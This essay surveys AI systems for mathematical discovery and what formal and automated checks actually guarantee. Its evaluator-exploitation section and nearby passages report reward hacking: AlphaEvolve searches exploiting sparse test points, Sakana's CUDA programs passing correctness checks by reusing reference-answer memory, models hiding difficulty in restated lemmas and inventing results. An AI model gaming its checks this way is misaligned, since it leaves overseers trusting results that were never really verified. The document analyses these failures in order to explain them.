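AlphaProof solved all three of these problems, each after two to three days of test-time training. They included Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. With AlphaGeometry 2's solution to the geometry problem, the combined score was 28 points out of 42, equal to a silver medal and one point short of gold. Two independent judges, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave AlphaProof's three proofs full marks. Contestants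 have hours rather than days, so the score doesn't show how the systems would have placed under contest rules.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Contest problems soon became too easy to separate the best systems. By 2026, two systems had solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest in Lean, and a third had solved 11, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Numina-Lean-Agent, one of the two that solved all 12, was built around a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.5, instead of a specially trained prover.

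Google DeepMind then turned to unsolved problems with AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several versions of the system. In the basic version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, receives a Lean file with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The model reasons in ordinary language and edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. If a session ends without a proof, the model adds notes for the next session on what it has learned.

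The full version adds two kinds of specialized search. First, the model can send an unproved step to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Second, an evolutionary search keeps a shared population of incomplete proofs, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. A cheaper Gemini model compares these proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players, to choose which ones to build on. A bad rating can waste money, but Lean still checks whether a proof is valid.

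Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 formal statements drawn from open problems of Paul Erdős, and it proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. One of the nine, Problem 125, involves the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, ...) and the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, ...). The problem is whether the sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers from 1 to $N$, once $N$ is large enough. The question had been open since 1996, and the answer is no. In one run, AlphaProof proved three of the four steps in the model's plan. The model split the fourth into smaller steps, and AlphaProof proved those too.

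Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count seven distinct problems among the nine statements. Nexus settled four outright, and whether it settled a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two remain open because Nexus proved only parts or variants of them.

The team also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. To catch bad translations, Nexus first had to prove that each Lean definition produced the correct opening terms of its sequence. Human reviewers then confirmed the statements of 44 conjectures that Nexus had proved.

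The failures followed two patterns. Often the best attempt moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when the prompt forbade this. Other attempts relied on supposedly well-known results that the model had made up. A reader might overlook either fault in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean both leave a `sorry` in the file, so the system cannot count the proof as complete.

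### How much does the specialized search add?

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried simpler versions of Nexus on the nine statements the full version had proved. The basic loop proved all nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, including Problem 125, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models proved any of the nine. These results therefore required a strong general model, and the specialized search mainly changed their cost.

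This comparison included only problems the full version had solved, so it could not show whether the basic loop would solve any that the full version would miss. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen the full version because simple loops were still doing poorly on contest problems when they planned the project. They attribute the improvement in simple loops to better language models and to the value of Lean's error messages, and they expect the full version's remaining advantage to shrink.

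*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested other models on the same 492 OEIS conjectures, using a simple loop and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, more than three times as many as Nexus, at a similar average cost of about $10 per success. Two differences complicate the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 was about three months newer than the model in Nexus, and nobody reviewed the 147 statements for translation errors, which can make a conjecture easier to settle.

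A fairer test compares systems that use the same model. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop, built at Meta, that lets a model search Mathlib, test fragments of a proof and see Lean's errors after every edit. After each rejected proof, the model summarizes what it has established and what went wrong, then continues. With the same Gemini model, the loop did at least as well as the full version of Nexus on five of the Erdős problems, at the same cost or less.

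The next table compares systems on 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of research problems written in Lean. The h1 results come from Moalla and colleagues, and the others come from the paper *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026). All 100 statements were already solved or known to be true, and half are below research level, for example checks that a definition behaves as intended.

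| System | Statements proved |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single answer without Lean | 22 |
| AlphaProof, tree search only | 49 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools | 68 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 matched Nexus's 66 proofs at a limit of $25 per problem instead of $100, and reached 73 at $150. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched an AlphaProof score of 50 for less than 30 cents per problem. AlphaProof ran without test-time training here, so its row understates what it can do with a large budget. The costs also exclude training the general models, which are far larger than AlphaProof's network.

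Even a simple loop has to be well designed. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier simple loop, but better in h1 at the same budget. Moalla and colleagues attribute the difference to more efficient use of tools and of text the model has already processed. They also found that letting one attempt run longer could be cheaper than starting again, and one successful attempt ran for 95 hours.

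AlphaProof's tree search and learned estimates let a small network find proofs it could not have written in one go. A strong general model can now plan a proof, break it into parts and repair its own mistakes, so it has less need for a separate program to organize the search. It still depends on Lean, as the same Gemini model proved 22 statements when limited to a single answer for each, and 73 when it could read Lean's responses and keep working.

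### Open problems as a test

Open problems make good tests because a model cannot have memorized their solutions, and Lean can check a proof without a known answer to compare it with. By November 2026, Formal Conjectures contained 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open. Firsching and colleagues set aside 100 open statements for testing, and in early runs with modest budgets, Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and Nexus failed on all 100. People and AI systems have since settled some of these, and the collection now lists 17 as solved, although three turned out to have been solved before. In October, Moalla and colleagues reported that h1 had settled eight of 236 open statements from the wider collection. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO.

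A formal proof of a statement in the collection can also confirm a newly announced result, because the statement was public before anyone proved it. Firsching and colleagues give the example of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. After a counterexample was announced in July, a Lean proof confirmed it against the version of the conjecture already in the collection.

Success rates depend heavily on the choice of problems. On a random sample of 100 OEIS conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44. Adamczewski found that each tenfold increase in spending added about ten percentage points to the success rate. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference. But most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of the full set, and Gemini had selected the conjectures partly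 because they looked suitable for automated proof.

FrontierMath Erdős uses much harder problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures for their difficulty and interest. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. In September, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

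Further attempts with larger budgets raised GPT-6 Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 including the failures. One of the five problems, from 1931, concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to $2^{n-1}$ form such a set, and its largest number is half of $2^n$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The model disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of $2^n$. Two of its four attempts at the problem succeeded, costing $405 and $1,384.

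These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean within its budget. If the argument relies on a standard result that Mathlib lacks, the model has to prove that result first, which can take more work than the new argument.

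## Is the new knowledge in the model or in its output?

When one of these systems finds something new, the knowledge could be in the model's weights, in the published output, or partly in both, depending on how the system divides the work.

| System | What the model proposes | What checks it | What remains | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | A short function | A program that runs it and scores the result | The function and the object it builds | No |
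| AlphaEvolve | Changes to a program | The user's evaluator | The program and any object it finds | No |
| AlphaGeometry | Extra points for a figure | A deduction engine | A proof | Yes, in training on generated theorems, but not during the search |
| AlphaProof | Lean tactics | Lean | A Lean proof | Yes, in training and, for the hardest problems, after it receives the problem |

Two tests help locate the knowledge. In the deletion test, we imagine deleting the model and consider whether the result would survive. In the question test, we ask the same model for the result directly, without the search.

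### Deleting the model

The results of all four systems would remain usable if the models that helped to find them were deleted. Lu used FunSearch's 512 vectors, and Dumas and colleagues used AlphaEvolve's coefficients, without needing the models. Anyone with a copy of Lean can recheck AlphaProof's proofs, and people can read AlphaGeometry's proofs step by step.

Deleting the model would instead make it harder to find more results, and how much harder differs greatly between systems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch's results do not depend much on which language model it uses, as long as the model has trained on enough code, so another model could replace Codey. Without its trained model, AlphaGeometry would solve little more than half as many olympiad problems. Google DeepMind would have to repeat a very expensive training run to replace AlphaProof's network.

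### Asking the model directly

FunSearch is the clearest case of knowledge that exists only in the output. Codey wrote only a function, which the greedy program used to build the set of 512 vectors. Generating a million samples did not change Codey's weights, so it learned nothing from the successful ones.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a result better than any published one can't have come straight from the training data. That rules out copying, but Codey might still have worked out the answer if prompted. In the closest published test, FunSearch without evolution never found the full symmetric admissible set.

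With AlphaEvolve, the answer depends on the problem. Independent sampling did as well as evolutionary search on some of the problems that Gideoni and colleagues tested, but it fell far short of AlphaEvolve's result for kissing numbers. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the model contributes even less directly to the result than Codey did. It writes a search method that a computer then uses to try millions of candidates, so the model doesn't have to produce the final object itself.

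AlphaGeometry 2's language models rarely solved a problem with their single most likely suggestion. Even when that suggestion worked, it only added points to the diagram, and the symbolic engine still had to find the proof.

### Results and skills

New knowledge can be a particular result, such as a cap set or a proof, or a skill that carries over to new problems, such as choosing which proof step to try. The results of AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are in the proofs they output, but their skill is in their weights, so their new knowledge is partly in the model and partly in its output.

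The best evidence of stored skill is that AlphaProof's final network did better with a short search than earlier versions did with far longer ones. Training had added something that more searching could not replace. The evidence is weaker for AlphaGeometry, because a faster engine did equally well with random points.

Test-time training makes the distinction less clear. When AlphaProof trains on variants of a single problem, some of the knowledge added to its weights may be useful only for that problem. The output can also contain a skill. FunSearch's bin-packing rule, a few lines of code that run without Codey, works on new lists of items as long as they resemble those it was evolved on.

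### Does search only bring out what pretraining put in?

Someone could object that FunSearch added nothing new because the result was already in the language model. After pretraining, its first and largest round of training, a language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. Codey wrote the function that builds the 512 vectors, so that function had some probability before the search began.

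If a model already contained every result to which it gave some probability, then a program that types at random would contain every theorem, true or false. The objection therefore works only with a measure of how close the model already was to the result.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers sketches such a measure for people in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). He treats a proof's difficulty as roughly the length of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. Experts who lack a hint of $k$ bits can try all $2^k$ possibilities, so he suggests a cost of something like

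$$2^k+t,$$

where $t$ is the time they need to complete the proof once they have the hint.

The same idea applies to a model. If it produces a result once in a thousand independent attempts, it is missing about 10 bits, and if once in a million, about 20. FunSearch's best run on the symmetric admissible set took 1.7 million calls, which would correspond to about 21 bits if the calls had been independent. But the scores determined which programs Codey was given next, and the runs without that feedback fell short. The evaluator therefore seems to have contributed much more than a final choice among Codey's samples. Even with this feedback, most runs failed to find the 512 vectors.

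Pretraining gave the model a tendency to write natural code, which is useful because many good mathematical objects have short descriptions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives the example of finding a graph with 50 vertices and as many edges as possible, but no triangles or cycles of length four. A short program can generate the best one, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, but the countless messy graphs where an ordinary search gets stuck may have no simple program. A model can favour short, regular programs without knowing anything about this graph.

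The objection applies least to AlphaGeometry. Its first model was never trained on human text, so it learned how to choose points only from theorems that the engine had generated.

The objection becomes more plausible with stronger models. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples than FunSearch did, and a basic loop with a strong general model was enough to prove the Erdős statements that the full AlphaProof Nexus proved. Two OpenAI models found new results in Wang and colleagues' collection without an external search procedure. But Gemini 3.1 Pro proved more than three times as many Lean statements when it could read Lean's feedback and continue as when it gave only one answer to each.

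Liu, who helped build several systems that write proofs in ordinary language, compares them with models working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, but a loop called Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, even with an expert's guidance, failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. Pharos, a team of agents running the same model, found one in 20 hours without guidance. These cases were selected, so they do not show how often either approach succeeds. They also support the objection in one respect, because language models do both the proving and the checking in Rethlas, and the improvement therefore did not depend on an outside evaluator. A model may be able to reach a result that it would not produce in one answer.

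Results therefore differ in how much of them was already in the model. Very little of what FunSearch found was already in its model. The general-purpose models of 2026 often contain the ingredients of a result, but how much work it takes to combine them is an open question.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model, working without an automated evaluator, had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could have substantially more pairs. The model proved that for some fixed $\delta>0$ and infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$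 pairs. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

The grid works because of how prime numbers factor among the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole and $i^2=-1$. The prime 5 equals $(2+i)(2-i)$, and dividing one factor by the other gives

$$\frac{2+i}{2-i}=\frac{3+4i}{5},$$

which lies exactly one unit from zero. Two points that differ by this number are therefore one unit apart. More primes give more such numbers, and Erdős's construction uses more and more of them. The model's proof keeps the set of primes fixed and enlarges the number system instead. In a larger system, the same prime can split into many more factors, which can combine in many more ways.

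Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two established theorems from number theory. The result would therefore remain available if the model were lost.

It also comes much closer to passing the question test than FunSearch's does. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added program to search through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues say that it generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition.

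A single answer can still contain a long search. OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, reports that the model quickly tried ideas from many areas, mostly to disprove the conjecture, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. The model both generated and judged ideas within its reasoning, and people checked the finished proof.

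The ingredients were in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the argument to several earlier works, and Melanie Matchett Wood, one of those colleagues, criticizes the model's paper for not citing closely related ideas. But number theorists had the same ingredients and had not found the disproof, so having the ingredients is not the same as knowing the result. Sawin explains that the natural generalization of Erdős's grid gives the same bound in every fixed number system, so nothing suggests that a larger system would help. The bound improves only when the number systems keep growing. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting them grow, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

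Wood believes that a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for it as they spent studying the model's proof. They had no reason to try, because most people believed the conjecture. The hint "look for a counterexample" was unusually valuable, even though it may be only one bit, in Gowers's terms. Liu notes that within days Anthropic reported an independent, slightly weaker disproof by its model Claude Mythos. This suggests that more than one model could find the result, although by then the conjecture was known to be false.

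Much about the discovery is still private. The model was internal, and OpenAI published only part of the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement gives neither the size of the collection nor the number of wrong proofs. Wood warns that without knowing about the failures, people can easily misjudge what such models can do. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing, but it already knew they could solve it.

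### The Jacobian conjecture

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is much easier to check, and less is public about how it was found. The conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of $n$ numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together cannot land on the same point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points can land on the same point, however far apart they are.

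On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that he had found with Claude Fable 5:

$$\begin{aligned}
F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is $-2$ everywhere, yet it sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. The last coordinate of the second point's image is $2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$, and the other two coordinates take only slightly longer to compute. A reader can do the whole check by hand or with any algebra program.

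The deletion test is therefore trivial. Within a day or so, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz used another proof assistant, Isabelle, to confirm that the map is a counterexample (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes how mathematicians extended the construction to every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case is still open.

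Blind search probably did not produce the map. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients all had to be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients. Something must have directed the search toward maps with a special structure, but the public record does not show how much of that direction came from Claude and how much from Alpöge, who had long experience with computational mathematics.

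Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. These accounts do not include the number of attempts or the instructions Claude received.

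A forum post from that summer, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, offers a partial version of the question test. Its author notes that Anthropic hides the model's chains of thought, and shares a prompt that led Fable to a counterexample. The prompt's hints include working in three dimensions and looking for a map that sends three points, rather than two, to the same point. Someone who knew the answer wrote those hints, so the run shows that Fable could complete the construction with help, not that it could have done so from the question alone.

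Asking a model what it believes about the conjecture is different from asking it to find a counterexample. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what mathematicians had thought before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the conjecture was still open. The post does not name the version of Claude, but even the version that helped Alpöge find the map could have given this answer, because helping to find it did not change the model's weights. In a new conversation, that version would know about the discovery only if someone told it or it looked the result up.

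## What does passing the check establish?

A result that remains in use after the model that produced it is gone is only as reliable as the check it passed, and some checks guarantee much more than others. The table ranks five kinds of check from strongest to weakest.

| Check | Example | What a pass guarantees | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test of a finite object | FunSearch's 512 vectors | The object has the tested property | The testing program has a bug |
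| Proof accepted by a kernel | The Lean proof about Kakeya sets in three dimensions | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
| Numerical approximation | A function tested for positivity at sample points | The condition holds at those points, up to rounding | The condition fails between them |
| Score on sample inputs | FunSearch's bin-packing rules | The program did this well on those inputs | It does worse on others |
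| Judgement by a language model | A written proof graded by a model | The model noticed no serious error | The model missed one |

An exact test comes first because it requires little trust. A program that tests the 512 vectors takes only a few lines of code, and anyone who doubts it can write another. A bug might make one program skip some pairs of vectors, but two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Lean's kernel is much longer, and few of its users could write their own.

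Language-model judges are at the other end of the table, and Liu reports how often they catch faulty proofs. The tests required a judge to reject at most 5 percent of valid solutions, then counted how many invalid ones it rejected. On 108 solutions to Putnam problems, 58 of them invalid, a single judgement by the open model gpt-oss-120b could meet the requirement only by accepting every solution, so it caught none of the invalid ones. A vote over 16 judgements caught 38 percent. OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real, caught 70 percent, or 90 percent after extra training for the second agent. On solutions to problems from current research, the trained version caught 62 percent.

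The model in those tests was deliberately weak, but strong models miss errors too. Liu and two colleagues had an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with it. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs.

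### Evaluator exploitation

A search keeps whatever scores highest, so it can keep a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. This is called evaluator exploitation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports this "cheating phenomenon" in its experiments with AlphaEvolve. In some of them, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at separate points. In others, the evaluator used unreliable answers from cheap language models.

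A small example shows how the first flaw works. Suppose the task is to find the smallest $c$ for which

$$f(x)=x^2-7x+c$$

is never negative between $x=0$ and $x=10$. The lowest point is at $x=3.5$, where $f(x)=c-12.25$, so the correct answer is 12.25. Now suppose the evaluator tests only whole numbers. Among those, the lowest values are at 3 and 4, where $f(x)=c-12$. The evaluator therefore accepts $c=12.01$, which gives these values:

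| $x$ | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $f(x)$ | 2.01 | 0.01 | −0.24 | 0.01 | 2.01 |

The function is positive at every whole number and negative between 3 and 4. The search would report an answer 0.24 better than the best possible one. This requires no intention to cheat, because the search selects lower values of $c$, and the lowest values that the evaluator accepts all depend on the gap between the test points. A better search gets $c$ closer to 12, which makes the error larger.

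Adding test points shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. With points 0.1 apart, a parabola of this shape can still dip 0.0025 below zero between two of them. That is hundreds of times larger than some improvements in this field, such as AlphaEvolve's gain of about 0.000003 on the Erdős problem.

Evaluators that measure speed have similar weaknesses. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to rewrite low-level programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company reported that many of the new programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outside programmers soon found that one of them, with a reported speed-up of about 150 times, was slower than the original. It had apparently passed the correctness test by returning memory that still held the reference program's correct answer.

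Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let programs avoid the correctness check. The harness had tested both speed and correctness, but the programs ran in the same memory as the reference answer. Sakana apologized, made the harness stricter and said it would revise its results.

### The kernel and the axioms

A Lean proof covers every case, including those that testing at sample points would leave unchecked. It still depends on Lean's kernel, the axioms and the formal statement.

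A kernel can have bugs that let it accept a false proof. *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants* (2026), a critical blog post, points out that Lean 4 has had several such bugs, whereas none are known in Lean 3. The post attributes them to features that Lean 4 added to make the kernel faster, such as arithmetic with very large numbers. It also says nobody has formally proved that if a term has two types, those types are equal by definition, which is a central property of Lean's underlying theory. Its claim that Lean 4 has no replacement for Lean 3's external checkers conflicts with *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), in which Lean's chief architect lists independent checking of exported proofs as a feature.

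How much these bugs matter depends on how a proof is produced. In the comments on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, one reader reports hearing that such bugs are so rare that they appear only in examples built to expose them. Another replies that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might find a way to use one. Both could be right, because a person who writes an honest proof is unlikely to hit a rare bug by accident, but a search that tries millions of candidates and keeps whatever the kernel accepts resembles a deliberate attack. Rechecking the proof with another of Lean's kernels helps, since a single proof is unlikely to exploit a different bug in each.

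The axioms are easier to inspect. Lean's standard three are these:

- two statements that imply each other are equal;
- it is possible to choose an element from any nonempty collection;
- equivalent objects can count as the same object, as 1/2 and 2/4 do among fractions.

Anyone can add another axiom to a Lean file, and if it contradicts the others, everything becomes provable. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this kind of check for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`, a tactic that uses Lean's compiler for part of the work and so increases the amount of code people have to trust.

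### One line to read instead of 17 million

Readers of a Lean proof can leave the proof to the kernel, but they still have to read the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's statement fits on a few short lines:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

According to the Riemann hypothesis, every complex number `s` at which the Riemann zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless `s` is 1 or one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. This statement is far shorter than Alpöge's Lean proof, which has about 17 million lines.

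Even this short text takes some knowledge of Lean to read correctly. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must return something for every input, so the statement includes the condition that `s` is not 1. Division can also mislead a reader, because Lean discards the remainder when dividing natural numbers, so `1 / 2` equals 0. Here the real part of `s` is a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division and the statement is correct.

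The statement also depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`. If that described a different function, the theorem could be true and have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Where the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=\frac{1}{1^s}+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots,$$

but the hypothesis concerns points where this sum has no finite value, so Mathlib has to define the function in a more complicated way. A reader can avoid working through that definition. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals the sum wherever the sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so these two theorems confirm that the definition is right.

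### Statements that said something else

The specification gap is the difference between what an evaluator tests and what people want. In formal mathematics, it is the difference between the Lean statement and the intended theorem. Formal versions of famous conjectures have had this gap even when people wrote them carefully and published them for anyone to inspect.

*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Its maintainers list the mistakes that they and others have found in it, including several from a September 2026 review. One definition of NP handled certificates incorrectly and so included every yes-or-no question. That included whether a program halts, which is not in P because no algorithm can decide it, so the formal statement of P ≠ NP would have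 followed immediately.

The collection's version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, had a different fault. The conjecture makes a claim about certain geometric spaces. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, showed that none of the spaces in the formal version had any complex points, so nothing could contradict the claim and it was automatically true. Repairing only this fault would have made the statement false, because it had a second one. The statement for Yang–Mills theory, a problem from quantum physics, was so loose that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy it.

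A mistake can also come from combining correct statements. The official Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them solves the problem. The collection once included the claim that at least one of the four is true. Alternative (A) says that without an external force, every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for all time. Alternative (C) says that for some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no such solution exists. If (A) is false, its counterexample also proves (C), with a force of zero and some rescaling. At least one of them must therefore be true, so the combined claim has a short Lean proof that uses no fluid dynamics.

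The kernel would have accepted proofs of all these faulty statements. A search would also find the easy proofs first, so a wrong formal statement, like a test with too few sample points, can let the search succeed without solving the intended problem.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)). The equations are

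$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u-\nu\Delta u+\nabla p=f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0,$$

where $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an external force. OpenAI's system constructed a smooth force that makes a fluid, initially at rest, spin faster and faster in a shrinking vortex until its speed grows without bound in a finite time. The fluid's energy stays finite. This proves alternative (C), and the same construction proves (D), the version for a fluid that repeats periodically in space. Liu puts the length of the Lean proof at about 230,000 lines.

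The dispute that followed was about whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts who work on the problem want to know whether a fluid can break down with no external force. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told him. Within two weeks, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the unforced case, because the breakdown disappears once the force is removed.

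Others were less troubled. Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy behind the result, pointed out that all real fluids are under some external force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description in 2000, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

Howlett calls the forced version a loophole. That fits what many experts wanted, but it is a little unfair, because the official text openly lists the forced version as one of four ways to solve the problem. OpenAI had assigned different alternatives to separate groups of agents, and the proof came from a group working on the forced version. Lean could not have revealed the mismatch between the official problem and the one mathematicians had in mind, because the formal statement agreed with the official one.

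In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof that the unforced equations can break down too, along with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote about it later that month, they had not yet released the numerical part of the argument, so others could not rerun the whole check.

### A correct theorem beside an unchecked proof

OpenAI also published a conventional paper explaining its Navier–Stokes proof, but the Lean code does not confirm that paper's argument step by step. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes differences between the two. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of a solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$, so it is a weaker result. For a later estimate involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

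Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they point out that the Lean code leaves these parts of the paper unchecked. Someone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere has to rely on the paper's own argument for it.

They show how easily this can happen with a simple claim, that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$$

is never negative when $x\ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and the model returned a valid Lean proof that used it. Lean accepted the proof because the claim is true, and the acceptance indicated nothing about the argument that the user had supplied. When the only requirement is that the code compiles, a model can meet it by repairing or replacing the original proof.

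Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text can be harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every text faithfully. This worst-case result does not rule out faithful translations of most papers, whose meaning is usually clear.

### 722 manuscripts, half of them unchecked

OpenAI's next large release mixed checked and unchecked results. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 problems. All came from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might be wrong (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Mathematicians who advised the company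 called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

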